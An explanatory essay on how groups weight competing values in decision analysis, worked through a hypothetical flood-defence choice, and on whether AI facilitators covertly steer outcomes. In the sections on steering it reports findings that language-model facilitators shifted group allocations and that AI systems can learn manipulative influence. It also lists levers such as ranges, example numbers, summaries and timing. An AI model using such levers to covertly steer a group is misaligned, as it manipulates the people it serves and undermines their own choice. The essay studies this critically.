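# Can AI Facilitate Group Value Trade-offs Without Covertly Steering the Outcome?

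## What is a facilitated value trade-off, and what would steering it mean?

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a decision maker must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. A hospital board makes a value trade-off when it judges how much it must shorten waiting lists to make up for less safe wards.

Groups facing these choices often bring in a facilitator, a person or AI system that runs the decision process without having a vote in it. One common format is the decision conference, which Cameron Peterson and his colleagues at Decision & Design Inc. began using in the late 1970s. The facilitator builds a numerical model of the group's choice during the meeting, and the group then tests it. Language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots, can now run live group discussions too. In *Real-Time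 Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that such facilitators shifted how small groups divided real money among charities, an effect they call "algorithmic steering". A small decision, worked out in full, helps show how a facilitator without a vote could do that.

### Why facts are not enough

In a hypothetical case, a town council wants to protect a riverside district from floods and has two options, a flood wall and a restored wetland. Its criteria are low cost, homes protected, and habitat. Before anyone discusses priorities, the council sets a range for each criterion, from the worst level it will consider to the best.

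| Criterion | Worst level (score 0) | Best level (score 1) | Flood wall | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | £20 million | £10 million | £12 million: 0.8 | £15 million: 0.5 |
| Homes protected | 0 | 1,000 | 900: 0.9 | 400: 0.4 |
| Habitat | 0 hectares | 50 hectares | 0 hectares: 0 | 50 hectares: 1 |

Councillors who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about what to build. The wall is cheaper and protects 500 more homes, while the wetland adds 50 hectares of habitat. Facts alone would be enough if one option did at least as well as the other on everything, but neither does. No further engineering study would settle how many protected homes the 50 hectares are worth, so the council has to make that judgment itself and express it as weights.

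The standard way to combine scores and weights is the additive value model:

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i v_i(a_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $a$ is an option and $a_i$ is its performance on criterion $i$. The value function $v_i$ converts that performance into a score between 0 and 1. In the flood case each value function is a straight line, so £15 million, halfway along the cost range, scores 0.5. The weight $w_i$ is how much it matters to move criterion $i$ from its worst level to its best, compared with making the same move on the other criteria.

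Adding up scores is legitimate only if the group's preferences over some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others, and a given change on one criterion is worth the same whatever those levels are (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*). A council that cared about habitat only once most homes were safe would break these conditions and would need another formula, such as a multiplicative one.

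Points are easier to assign than decimals, and facilitators have several procedures for eliciting them. Say the council gives 100 points to the move from no homes protected to 1,000, and 75 points to the move from £20 million down to £10 million. The wall then scores 75 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.9 = 150 points, with nothing for habitat. The wetland scores 75 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.4 = 77.5 points, plus all the points the council gives to habitat, because it has the full score there. The two options tie when habitat gets 72.5 points. The wall scores higher below this break-even value, and the wetland scores higher above it.

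If the council gives habitat 75 points, the points add up to 250 and the weights are 0.30 for cost, 0.40 for homes and 0.30 for habitat. The wetland wins by 0.61 to 0.60. At 70 points, the wall wins by about the same margin. So a five-point change in the answer to one question, which few people could answer precisely, is enough to change what the town builds.

Results this close occur in practice. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes a ranking of seven categories of dry food by overall impact, which Montibeller helped the UN's food and health agencies make. Cereals and grains came first on the baseline estimates, but dried protein products moved slightly ahead when the analysts used the lower or upper bounds of the experts' estimates. The uncertain inputs were estimates of fact rather than weights, but changing the weights can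 reverse a close ranking in the same way.

### Why a weight needs a range

A weight of 0.30 for habitat means that going from 0 to 50 hectares counts three-quarters as much as going from 0 to 1,000 protected homes, not that habitat makes up 30% of what the council cares about. Montibeller calls weights scaling constants for this reason. In his view, the most common mistake in eliciting them is to assume that they express "direct importance", as though one could rate habitat in general against homes in general.

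This mistake can change which option wins. Suppose the facilitator had drawn the habitat scale from 0 to 100 hectares, perhaps because someone had once proposed a larger wetland. The same 50 hectares would score 0.5. If the councillors still gave habitat 75 points, the wetland's total would drop from 152.5 to 115 and the wall would win easily, although nobody had changed their mind. To value each hectare as much as before, they would have to give habitat 150 points.

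People do not make that correction reliably. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. The other two methods, which ask people to compare specific changes, produced weights that did change with the range, but less than the model requires. Without a stated range, "Habitat: 75 points" therefore has no definite meaning, and whoever sets the range has some influence over the result.

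### What a facilitator controls

In the meetings that Montibeller describes, the analyst is also the group's neutral facilitator and so manages both the content of the analysis and the process of deciding. For example, the two-day food-ranking meeting in Rome opened with two criteria, international trade and burden of disease. During the facilitated discussion, the group agreed to add two more, vulnerabilities in how people consume the foods and in how firms produce them. Montibeller had asked the experts to type their concerns into a shared map so that they would not leave out something important. That seems like good practice, but a facilitator who skipped the exercise might have ended up with a different model.

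In the flood case, the facilitator has at least these points of control:

- The criteria. If habitat never makes it onto the list, the wall wins by 150 points to 77.5.
- The ranges, which can reverse the result in the way just described.
- The order of questions. Councillors who have just spent twenty minutes on flooded living rooms may answer the habitat question differently from councillors who have just looked at photographs of the marsh.
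- Example numbers. "You might say 60, for instance" and "you might say 80, for instance" sit on opposite sides of the break-even.
- Summaries. If three councillors propose 60, 70 and 95 points, the middle answer is 70 and the average is 75. A facilitator can truthfully report either as where the group stands, and the wall wins on one and the wetland on the other.
- The moment of closing. If the group's figure for habitat is creeping upwards as people talk, the time at which the facilitator calls a halt can pick the winner.

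A facilitator can do all of this without arguing for an option or getting a fact wrong. Most of it is part of the job, since somebody has to choose the first question and decide when to end the discussion.

### Steering, and covert steering

Steering occurs when the facilitator shifts the group's result in a particular direction, whether intentionally or not. The result is the weights and the option that comes out ahead. The shift is relative to what the same group would have decided under different facilitation. A council decides only once, so nobody can observe that comparison directly. To detect steering, researchers need many groups and tests that separate steering from help.

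The definition does not cover pressure from sources other than a facilitator. In a project on animal health threats for the UK environment department, Montibeller's team elicited clearly different weights for four kinds of impact, with public health weighted most heavily. The final version of the tool still gave each 25%, because different weights would have been politically difficult to justify. This distorted the stated priorities, but it was not steering by a facilitator.

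Influence on the process is a separate matter, and every facilitator needs it. A facilitator who persuades a silent councillor to speak changes the meeting and may change its result. Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator influence in group support systems*, describe a paradox in which facilitators are supposed to improve how a group decides without deciding for it, yet the influence they need to do this changes what the group decides. A changed result therefore doesn't prove misconduct, and steering can occur even when the process looks undisturbed. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement within groups separately from what the groups chose. They found that the money going to particular charities shifted with no significant change in agreement, so checking agreement alone would have missed the effect.

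Griffith and colleagues allow for both unintended bias and facilitators with agendas of their own. The two are harder to tell apart in AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system can learn to influence people without its designers wanting it to, either because it imitates human text that contains manipulation or because training on approval or clicks rewards such influence. They define a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. But they find no consensus on how to establish this, and some of the proposed tests need access to the system's internal model of the world, which researchers cannot readily get from a language model. This difficulty is a good reason to keep intent out of the definition of steering. Intent still matters for assigning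 blame and choosing a remedy, since training may help a well-meaning facilitator but will do little about one with an agenda.

Covert steering is steering that participants have not been told about and cannot readily detect. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The definition used here drops "attempting", for the reasons just given, and concerns awareness of the shift rather than of its cause. When a facilitator writes "for instance, 80 points" on the screen, every councillor can see the number but not the answer they would have given without it, so the steering can be covert. This is true even if the council has been told that its facilitator is a language model. A facilitator who says "I think you are undervaluing habitat, and here is why" may also steer the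 group, but does so openly, and the councillors can push back.

Covert steering and manipulation overlap only in part. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making, so a clumsy choice of range, which exploits nobody, would not count. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues more generally that being hidden is a poor test of whether influence is manipulative, because many hidden influences are not manipulative and some important forms of manipulation are not hidden. Guilt-tripping a colleague in front of the whole council would be an example of manipulation that is not hidden. One can investigate whether a group's result moved, and whether the group could tell, without first settling what manipulation is.

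### Preferences that form during the questions

Much of the psychology of decision-making suggests that councillors may not arrive with a habitat weight already in mind for a facilitator to shift. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, treated judgment and choice as constructive. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than reporting preferences they already had. If each councillor did arrive with a weight in mind, a neutral facilitator would be easy to define as one who elicited it without changing it.

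Slovic describes an experiment that resembles the council's problem. Respondents chose between two highway safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied which programme they preferred. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives, for example, should reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured it. The two questions should have produced the same ranking, but the results were nearly opposite. According to the explanation Slovic reports, people lean on the most important criterion when they choose, partly because it gives them an easy way to justify the choice, and make more quantitative comparisons when they have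 to produce a number. If the same holds for the council, asking "wall or wetland?" will tend to favour whichever option does better on the criterion the councillors care about most, while asking how many hectares would make up for 500 homes may not.

Economists resisted findings of this kind. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit a related result, in which people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher selling price on the one they turned down. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, designed their experiments to address them, and still found the inconsistency. Later experimenters eliminated it in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A council that decides once about a wetland has none of these conditions. Slovic singles out valuing environmental changes as a complex and unfamiliar task in which one would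 not expect stable preferences.

People can still have values before anyone asks about them. A councillor may be quite sure that homes matter more than marshland but have no view on whether habitat deserves 70 points or 75, even though the break-even point lies between those two numbers. Sun and colleagues conclude that value functions, the rules that turn performance into scores, have no objectively "true" version to compare an answer with, though one can still check whether different starting points produce different answers. The same reasoning applies to weights.

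A facilitator therefore cannot be neutral by leaving the group's weights as they were. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" for doing it well. On that view, a facilitator is responsible for how well the group's preferences are constructed, including whether another equally careful set of questions would have led to the same choice. Doctors are in much the same position when they explain treatments to a patient. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that a doctor helps construct the patient's preferences and should do so consciously but without domination, though MacLean offered no simple guidelines for doing this.

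## How are stakeholders' weights elicited and combined?

If a group forms its preferences while answering questions, those preferences depend heavily on which questions the facilitator asks. Facilitators can choose from several standard sets of questions, most of which are designed for the additive model. For these, the group has to supply a value function for each criterion and then a set of weights.

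### Midvalue splitting

The value functions in the flood table are straight lines, so the first hundred protected homes count exactly as much as the last hundred. A facilitator can test this assumption with midvalue splitting, in which the council looks for the level that divides a range into two equally valuable parts. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) formally defines this level, the midvalue, as the point where the decision maker would give up the same amount of some other criterion to get from the worst level to the midvalue as from the midvalue to the best level. The facilitator might ask, "At what number of protected homes would you pay as much to get there from zero as to go from there to 1,000?"

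That number scores 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives the levels that score 0.25 and 0.75, and the facilitator joins the points. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends this procedure because people only have to say when two changes feel equal, without putting a number on how strongly they feel.

Suppose the councillors answer 400, because they care most about protecting the first few streets. The wetland's score on homes rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and the wall's from 0.90 to about 0.92. The break-even for habitat then falls from 72.5 points to about 64, so a council that gives habitat 70 points would now build the wetland instead of the wall.

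Some practitioners skip this step. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, accepted straight-line functions wherever more is always better or always worse. He reported that the resulting totals typically correlate above 0.99 with those from curved functions. That is reassuring when comparing many varied options, but much less so when two options are nearly tied.

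### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the facilitator asks how much it would matter to move each criterion from its worst level to its best. One way to do this is to describe imaginary plans that each have a single criterion at its best level and everything else at its worst. Montibeller used this format for the food ranking in Rome. For the flood decision, the plans and one possible set of answers would be:

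| Imaginary plan | Cost | Homes protected | Habitat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | £20 million | 0 | 0 hectares | 0 |
| Cheap | £10 million | 0 | 0 hectares | 75 |
| Safe | £20 million | 1,000 | 0 hectares | 100 |
| Green | £20 million | 0 | 50 hectares | 70 |

The councillors first rank the plans. The baseline gets 0 points by definition, the favourite gets 100, and the councillors place the others in between. Giving the cheap plan 75 means that saving £10 million is worth three-quarters as much as protecting 1,000 homes. Dividing each plan's points by the total of 245 gives weights of 0.306 for cost, 0.408 for homes and 0.286 for habitat. The wall's overall value is 0.306 × 0.8 + 0.408 × 0.9 = 0.612. The wetland's is 0.306 × 0.5 + 0.408 × 0.4 + 0.286 × 1 = 0.602.

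Asking about swings takes each criterion's range into account. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, gives the example of a family buying a car, who should give safety a low weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

### SMART

Edwards disliked asking people about imaginary plans because, in his experience, their answers were unreliable and did not represent their real preferences. Worse, the questions bored newcomers until they either rejected the whole process or fell into "acceptance of answers suggested by the sequence of questions", which is an early description of something very close to steering. He thought the remedy was to keep the questions simple.

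Edwards's alternative was the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, or SMART. The group ranks the criteria by importance and gives the least important one 10 points. It then works up the list, asking how many times as important each criterion is as those below it. If cost gets 20 points and homes get 80, the group should consider cost a quarter as important as homes. People revise earlier numbers that no longer fit. Dividing each criterion's points by the total gives its weight. Edwards started at 10 rather than 1 so that people could make fine distinctions in whole numbers.

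Whole numbers are still coarse for a choice as close as the council's. If the council gives habitat 10 points, cost 11 and homes 14, the wall wins 21.4 to 21.1. If homes get 13 instead, the wetland wins 20.7 to 20.5.

SMART also has a problem with ranges. Edwards wanted the weights to reflect real changes in desirability, and he wrote that explaining this usually took careful instruction. But his participants rated importance at step six, before the minimum and maximum plausible levels were introduced at step eight. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) presented a later version, which uses swing weights, as an improvement.

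### The tradeoff procedure

In the tradeoff procedure, the council compares two imaginary plans instead of using points. The facilitator adjusts one plan, usually on the most important criterion (here, homes), until the council finds the two equally good. Both plans cost £20 million. One has 50 hectares of habitat and protects no homes, while the other has no habitat and protects some number of homes. The facilitator asks how many homes the second plan would have to protect to be as good as the first.

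Under the additive model, everything at its worst level contributes nothing, so an indifferent answer gives a simple equation:

$$w_k = w_B\, v_B(x_B) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w_k}{w_B} = v_B(x_B)$$

Here $B$ is the most important criterion, $k$ is the one under comparison, and $x_B$ is the level of $B$ that makes the two plans equally good. If the council answers 700 homes, and the value function is the original straight line, habitat's weight is 0.7 times that of homes. The council might then answer that saving £10 million is worth protecting 750 homes, a ratio of 0.75. Since the weights must add up to 1, homes get a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.75 + 0.7) = 0.408, as in the swing weighting example. A problem with $n$ criteria needs $n-1$ of these pairs.

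The break-even is also easier to grasp in this form. The wetland beats the wall if the council values 50 hectares of habitat more than protecting 725 homes. Councillors can argue about that more sensibly than about whether habitat deserves 72 points or 73. But the answer depends on the value function for homes, so a mistake in that function carries over into every weight.

### The analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method

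In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare the criteria two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, attaches numbers to verbal answers: equal is 1, moderately more is 3, strongly more 5, very strongly more 7 and extremely more 9, with the even numbers as compromises. The answers go into a matrix $A$, in which each entry is the reciprocal of its mirror image: if homes count twice as much as cost, cost counts half as much as homes. The weights $w$ then solve

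$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If the answers fit together perfectly, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $n$, the number of criteria. Otherwise it is larger, and Saaty measures the excess with a consistency index, $(\lambda_{\max}-n)/(n-1)$. Dividing that by the average index for matrices filled in at random gives the consistency ratio, which he accepts up to about 10%.

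Suppose a councillor rates homes as twice as important as cost, cost as twice as important as habitat, and homes as three times as important as habitat. The first two answers imply that homes are four times as important as habitat, so the answers are somewhat inconsistent, but $\lambda_{\max}$ is only 3.009 and they easily pass the consistency test. The weights are 0.54 for homes, 0.30 for cost and 0.16 for habitat, and the wall wins by a wide margin. If the councillor had instead rated habitat as twice as important as homes, the preferences would be circular, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be 3.5 and the answers would fail the test.

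The scale is coarse for criteria of similar weight. In the swing weights above, homes weighed 1.33 times as much as cost and 1.43 times as much as habitat, but a councillor answering in whole numbers must choose 1 or 2. The winning option changes between those two answers. If the councillor calls all three criteria equal, the wetland wins by 0.63 to 0.57, but if they rate homes 2 against each of the others, the wall wins by 0.65 to 0.58.

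The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons. The person picks the most and the least important criterion, then rates the most important against all the others and all the others against the least important, again from 1 to 9. Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022), in *Best-worst Tradeoff method*, describe the calculation, which finds the weights whose ratios come as close as possible to the answers:

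$$\min_w \; \max_j \left\{ \left|\frac{w_B}{w_j} - a_{Bj}\right|, \; \left|\frac{w_j}{w_W} - a_{jW}\right| \right\}$$

Here $a_{Bj}$ is the rating of the best criterion against criterion $j$, and $a_{jW}$ is the rating of $j$ against the worst. The councillor's answers of 2, 2 and 3 give weights of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, almost the same as before. The largest mismatch is 0.21, where zero would mean that the answers were fully consistent.

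Neither method's standard questions include the ranges of the criteria, so Liang and colleagues combined the best-worst method with the tradeoff procedure. In their version, people identify the levels at which they are indifferent when trading off criteria against the best criterion and against the worst. Using two opposite reference points is also meant to reduce anchoring.

### Effort, ranges and consistency

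| Method | Are ranges in the question? | Judgments for eight criteria | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | Yes | A ranking and 7 ratings | None built in |
| SMART, as of 1976 | No | A ranking and 7 ratings | People review the implied ratios |
| Tradeoff procedure | Yes | A ranking and 7 indifference levels | Only with extra pairs |
| Analytic hierarchy process | No | 28 ratings | Consistency ratio |
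| Best-worst method | No | 13 ratings | Largest mismatch |

The tradeoff procedure is harder than the counts suggest, because each indifference level may take several rounds of adjustment and the group needs a value function first. Rankings are easier, and the Government Analysis Function's guide describes them as highly repeatable, unlike direct ratings of strength of preference. But a ranking is often not enough to settle the choice. A council that ranks homes first, cost second and habitat third could still end up with either option, depending on the sizes of the gaps between those priorities.

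Liang and colleagues call the lack of a consistency check in swing weighting a serious shortcoming. Facilitators can address it by following Montibeller's advice to cross-check the weights with a few tradeoff questions. A council that has given habitat 70 points should be indifferent between 50 hectares and 700 homes. If it asks for 800 homes, it has contradicted itself, and in this case the two answers lead to different decisions about what to build.

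But a good consistency ratio is very weak evidence that a group wasn't steered, because the test detects people who contradict themselves but can't detect people whose answers have all moved in the same direction. For example, a council that talked only about the marsh all morning might give habitat 85 points and then ask for 850 homes in exchange, and those answers would be consistent with each other.

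### Combining the answers of a group

So far the council has given a single set of answers. But three councillors who agree on 100 points for homes and 75 for cost disagree on habitat, wanting to give it 60, 70 and 95. Using their own weights, two of them favour the wall and one favours the wetland.

Under the Green Book supplement, the group would discuss the weights while the facilitator seeks a consensus and notes any differences that remain. The group later varies the weights to see whether those differences affect the ranking. In the supplement's example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, with small cuts elsewhere, swaps the top two options. Discussion can bring out reasons that aren't visible in a number, such as a councillor's knowledge that the marsh also protects the drinking water. But once the group has settled on 75 points, the record doesn't show who changed their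 weight or whether they were persuaded or just tired. Montibeller lists several ways this can go wrong, including pressure to conform, domination by a strong leader, and polarization, in which discussion strengthens the majority's initial view.

Strategic members can open with an extreme number and make a show of conceding, or refuse to move at all, though they do have to defend their numbers aloud. The Government Analysis Function suggests that facilitators challenge views that look unduly biased by asking how they relate to the organisation's objectives. This is sensible, but it also lets the facilitator choose which members have to defend their numbers.

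Averaging avoids the need for agreement. The mean of 60, 70 and 95 is 75, so the wetland wins, even though two of the three councillors prefer the wall. The mean doesn't show that split, and a councillor can change the result by exaggerating. If the one who answered 60 claims 50 instead, the mean drops to 71.7 and the wall wins. The median is harder to manipulate here because it stays at 70 whether the highest answer is 95 or 100, but this also means it doesn't reflect how strongly the third councillor feels. When people disagree about several criteria, the median weights may not add up to 1, in which case somebody has to rescale them.

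People do hold information back in practice, for strategic or privacy reasons, according to Zaraté, Camilleri and Kilgour's *Multi-Criteria Group Decision Making with Private and Shared Criteria* (2017). Their software lets each group member enter scores and weights separately, then combines them. In a trial with 14 students choosing mobile phones for an imaginary company, a large majority thought it better to have some private criteria alongside the shared ones. This result measures what the students were comfortable with, not whether they answered honestly.

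A group can also combine discussion with averaging. Edwards preferred to have the group talk first, so that everyone started from the same information, and then to collect separate judgments. Montibeller's team reversed the order for scoring proposed studies at the UK National Audit Office. Assessors scored the studies alone, and the group then reviewed those with widely differing scores. Individual scoring limits the group's influence, and reviewing only the disputed studies gives people less opportunity to push a pet project.

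The remaining approach is to keep the sets of weights separate and see which options do well under all of them. Suppose the council has a third option, a low wall with a strip of marsh, that costs £14 million, protects 600 homes and restores 10 hectares. It scores 117 points on the first councillor's weights and 124 on the third's. The flood wall scores 150 on both, so the council can drop the low wall without settling its disagreement about habitat. It still can't choose between the other two options, and a facilitator who reports "no agreed winner" may hide that the split is two to one. This approach also gives each member something like a veto. If all three councillors preferred the flood wall, one of them could still keep the wetland under consideration by overstating their weight for habitat as 95 points.

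Montibeller describes a project on malaria test kits in Uganda in which separate sets of weights did lead to an answer. His team elicited value functions and swing weights from buyers, distributors and retailers, and used them to design new kits. One new design beat the existing kits when the three groups counted equally, and this result held when the team varied how much each group counted. A facilitator who wants a single ranking still has to decide how much each group counts.

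The same logic works for one person who can't give exact weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps every set of weights that fits a person's comparisons and gives a verdict only if all of them agree on it. In a test on 4,847 later records from 80 evaluators, more comparisons narrowed the weights and allowed more verdicts, but the verdicts also disagreed more often with what was observed.

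### Elicitation by language models

Some uses of language models in weighting involve no elicitation from stakeholders. In one setup in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), the model is prompted to name three to five criteria, assign the weights by pairwise comparison, score the options and pick the best, and nobody else contributes a preference. The output looks just like the result of a stakeholder workshop, which is a good reason to ask where a table of weights came from.

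*CritLens* (2026) describes a system that starts in a similar way but involves people later. Given a request such as choosing printers for a remote team, the model proposes four to six main criteria, compares them on Saaty's scale and calculates starting weights. The software checks that the consistency ratio is below 0.1, and a person can then review the result. The ratio measures only how consistent the model's comparisons are with each other, so whether the weights reflect stakeholders' priorities depends on how willing the reviewer is to change numbers already on the screen.

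Other systems infer weights from what a person has written. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a language model turns a description of what someone wants into a weight for each numerical feature. The software finds the best item under those weights, and the model revises the weights over several rounds. This takes the user very little effort, but a sentence like "I'd rather not change planes, but I'm on a budget" is compatible with many sets of weights, and the model has to choose among them.

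Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models fill in a person's missing preferences consistently. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. If a model answers that the person would pay at most $500 for one flight and $420 for another, it should also answer that, at equal prices, the second would have to become $80 cheaper. The researchers found large, persistent disagreements, especially between the two kinds of question. Averaging over repeated calls doesn't remove them, because they are not random noise. As with Slovic's highway programmes, the form of the question changed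 the implied preference, but here the models answered in the person's place. Ford and colleagues add that a model could be consistent and still be wrong about its user.

The same concern applies when a language model answers in place of the respondent. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has a language model repeatedly choose between two ways to run an emergency department, then uses a statistical model to derive weights from the choices. Because these choices can depend on which option comes first, the statistical model includes a term for presentation order, and the study compares the statistical model's predictions with predictions based on order alone.

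*GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a system that works more like a facilitator. It interviews the user, keeps a running estimate of their preferences, and picks each question according to how much the answer should improve that estimate. In experiments on investment portfolios, it consistently reduced regret (the gap between the recommended option and the best one for that user) within a few questions, compared with earlier methods and with language models alone. The users were simulated personas with built-in preferences, which makes accuracy easy to measure but leaves out the possibility that the questions themselves shape what people want.

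In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) questioned real people about how a transplant system should balance goals such as survival after surgery, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. They criticise existing approaches, including the use of the analytic hierarchy process to set weights for allocating organs, because these require stakeholders to compare patients or their attributes rather than the results they want from the system. Participants instead chose between pairs of overall outcomes.

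An algorithm, not a language model, chose the questions, and each answer ruled out some possible sets of weights. In the flood case, a councillor who prefers 50 hectares to 600 protected homes rules out every set that gives habitat less than 0.6 times the weight of homes. The next question might offer 800 homes instead. After about 40 questions per person, the researchers had a set of weights for each person and combined these into a single set for the transplant policy.

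They also compared this simple weighted sum with language models that were given the participants' answers and any written explanations. None of the language models was more accurate. Zilberstein and colleagues also report that their optimised policy achieves 95% of the best possible value, against 66% for the current US policy. Those percentages are calculated from the elicited weights, so they measure how well each policy serves the weights, not whether the weights are right.

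This check is better than one on simulated personas because it uses real people. It still would not detect whether the interview had changed someone's priorities, since the weights would fit the new priorities. To detect that, researchers would have to give comparable people different interviews and compare the resulting weights.

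## Has facilitated decision analysis helped groups decide?

Facilitators built weighted models with live groups for more than four decades before language models began running such discussions. Participants mostly rate these meetings as better than their ordinary ones. There is much less evidence that the groups make better decisions, and very little on whether a different facilitator would have led the same group to the same choice.

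The decision conference began partly by accident. Phillips (2025) recalls in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that Cameron Peterson expected the head of Westinghouse's elevator division to bring a small top team to a workshop at the offices of Peterson's firm, but about 20 managers came. Peterson worked with all of them for three days while his firm's report writers wrote up the meeting in the evenings, and each manager went home with a copy of the agreed results. The managers still disagreed about some of the inputs, but Peterson could show them how those disagreements affected the outcome. Lawrence Phillips then developed the method at the London School of Economics (LSE), where he led the Decision Analysis Unit.

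### A conference from invitation to final run

Preparation starts with a "calling note", a letter from the client that tells each participant what the meeting is for, what stages to expect and what to think about beforehand. *Decision conferencing* (Phillips, 2006) describes the standard format, a two-day meeting in which an impartial facilitator guides the process without contributing to the content. The facilitator opens by asking what issues the group wants to deal with, then mostly listens. The group then builds a model, looks at the first results, and changes whatever seems wrong.

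In one of Phillips's cases, for example, the managers of a shampoo brand were defending their advertising budget against head office. They compared six options, including carrying on as before, on eight kinds of benefit and three kinds of cost. Using swing weights, they gave long-term profitability 100 points and short-term profitability 80. The case is reprinted in *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support*, a report for the US Army by Humphreys and Wisudha (1990).

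The group then argued about how much costs should count, so the facilitator ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the total weight on costs from 0 to 100%. One option came out ahead at the group's starting weight of 50%, but wider distribution beat it when the weight was below 30%. Several participants thought costs were relatively unimportant and found wider distribution very attractive, so the disagreement over the weight could affect the choice.

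At this point the group decided that it had been working on the wrong problem and should be asking how to divide the money between advertising, promotion and distribution. The next morning, the managers for these three areas described what they would do with more money or less. Their options could be combined into 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 packages. The group scored these on growth, market leadership and profit, and the computer plotted the most beneficial package at each cost.

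The model's suggested improvement was to speed up distribution, drop promotions and leave advertising alone. The managers agreed that the current promotion campaign was feeble, but wanted to see what would happen if they ran a proper one and cut advertising instead. That package cost 23.0 units, against 22.1 for the existing plan, and was almost as good as anything available at that price. They chose it, partly for reasons that weren't in the model, and put all the new strategies into effect within a month.

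This is a good example of a group using a model without simply adopting its results. But the case ends with the plans in place, before any sales figures, and nobody knows what the managers would have done with another facilitator or without one. Phillips may well be right to credit the group with discovering the real problem, but he was describing his own method.

### What counts as finished, and what counts as content

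Phillips calls a model "requisite" when it is good enough to resolve the problem. His original test was whether participants had stopped having new intuitions about the problem. He later added the test of whether the decision maker's initial unease had gone.

Phillips took the second test from his work with Robb Wilmot, the head of the British computer company ICL, who had to allocate £200 million to developing alternatives to mainframes. A few days after the decision conference, Wilmot came to the LSE and kept trying changes to the model until he suddenly announced that he knew what to do. Phillips writes that he still has no idea what Wilmot decided, and that it doesn't matter. That makes sense if the purpose is to help a client move forward. But the loss of unease is a weak test of the decision, because a group would also lose its unease if its facilitator had steered it into a confident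 choice.

The rule against contributing content is also harder to follow than it sounds. Phillips tells facilitators never to tell a client what to do, but he lets them introduce ideas with "I wonder if" and, later, "Have you thought about". He warns that using the second phrase too early means contributing to content. He also counts silence as an intervention, so the rule can reduce a facilitator's influence but can't remove it.

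Phillips describes working with a healthcare company that wanted to compare agents that enhance MRI images. Its experts agreed on the data but not on weights for the eight criteria, because the weights depended on the patient. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient, and they produced a set of weights. He was ready to stop there, but the experts objected that the model wouldn't apply to many of their patients. Phillips eventually realised that he had imported the idea of an average patient from his work with drug regulators, who make decisions about whole populations. The experts went on to describe eight types of patient, each with its own set of weights.

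Nobody intended this, and the first set of weights looked like a good result. The experts caught the problem because they knew far more about patients than the facilitator did. A town council facing an unfamiliar choice between homes and habitat would be less able to notice such a problem.

### The public-sector record

The most thorough case in Phillips's account is the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which UK ministers set up in 2003 to recommend what to do with the country's more dangerous nuclear waste. Working with the consultancy Catalyze, the committee held many decision conferences during 2005 and arrived at 26 criteria. Technical experts scored six storage options and three forms of deep disposal. An outside organisation collected the weights from others, including local governments, learned societies, and younger and older citizens.

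Deep disposal scored highest under every stakeholder group's weights. It still scored highest, by a somewhat smaller margin, when the committee gave it the experts' pessimistic scores and its competitor the optimistic ones. For the first time, all nine members agreed. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had said he would never accept deep disposal. When Phillips asked him why he had changed his mind, he answered, "Because all the other options are worse!" The government accepted the recommendation in October 2006, but nineteen years later it had not chosen a site.

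This is better evidence than the shampoo case, because different people supplied the scores and the weights, and the result held despite large changes to both. A single facilitator couldn't easily have produced it by changing one number. But everyone used the same list of criteria and the same ranges, and varying the weights doesn't test those.

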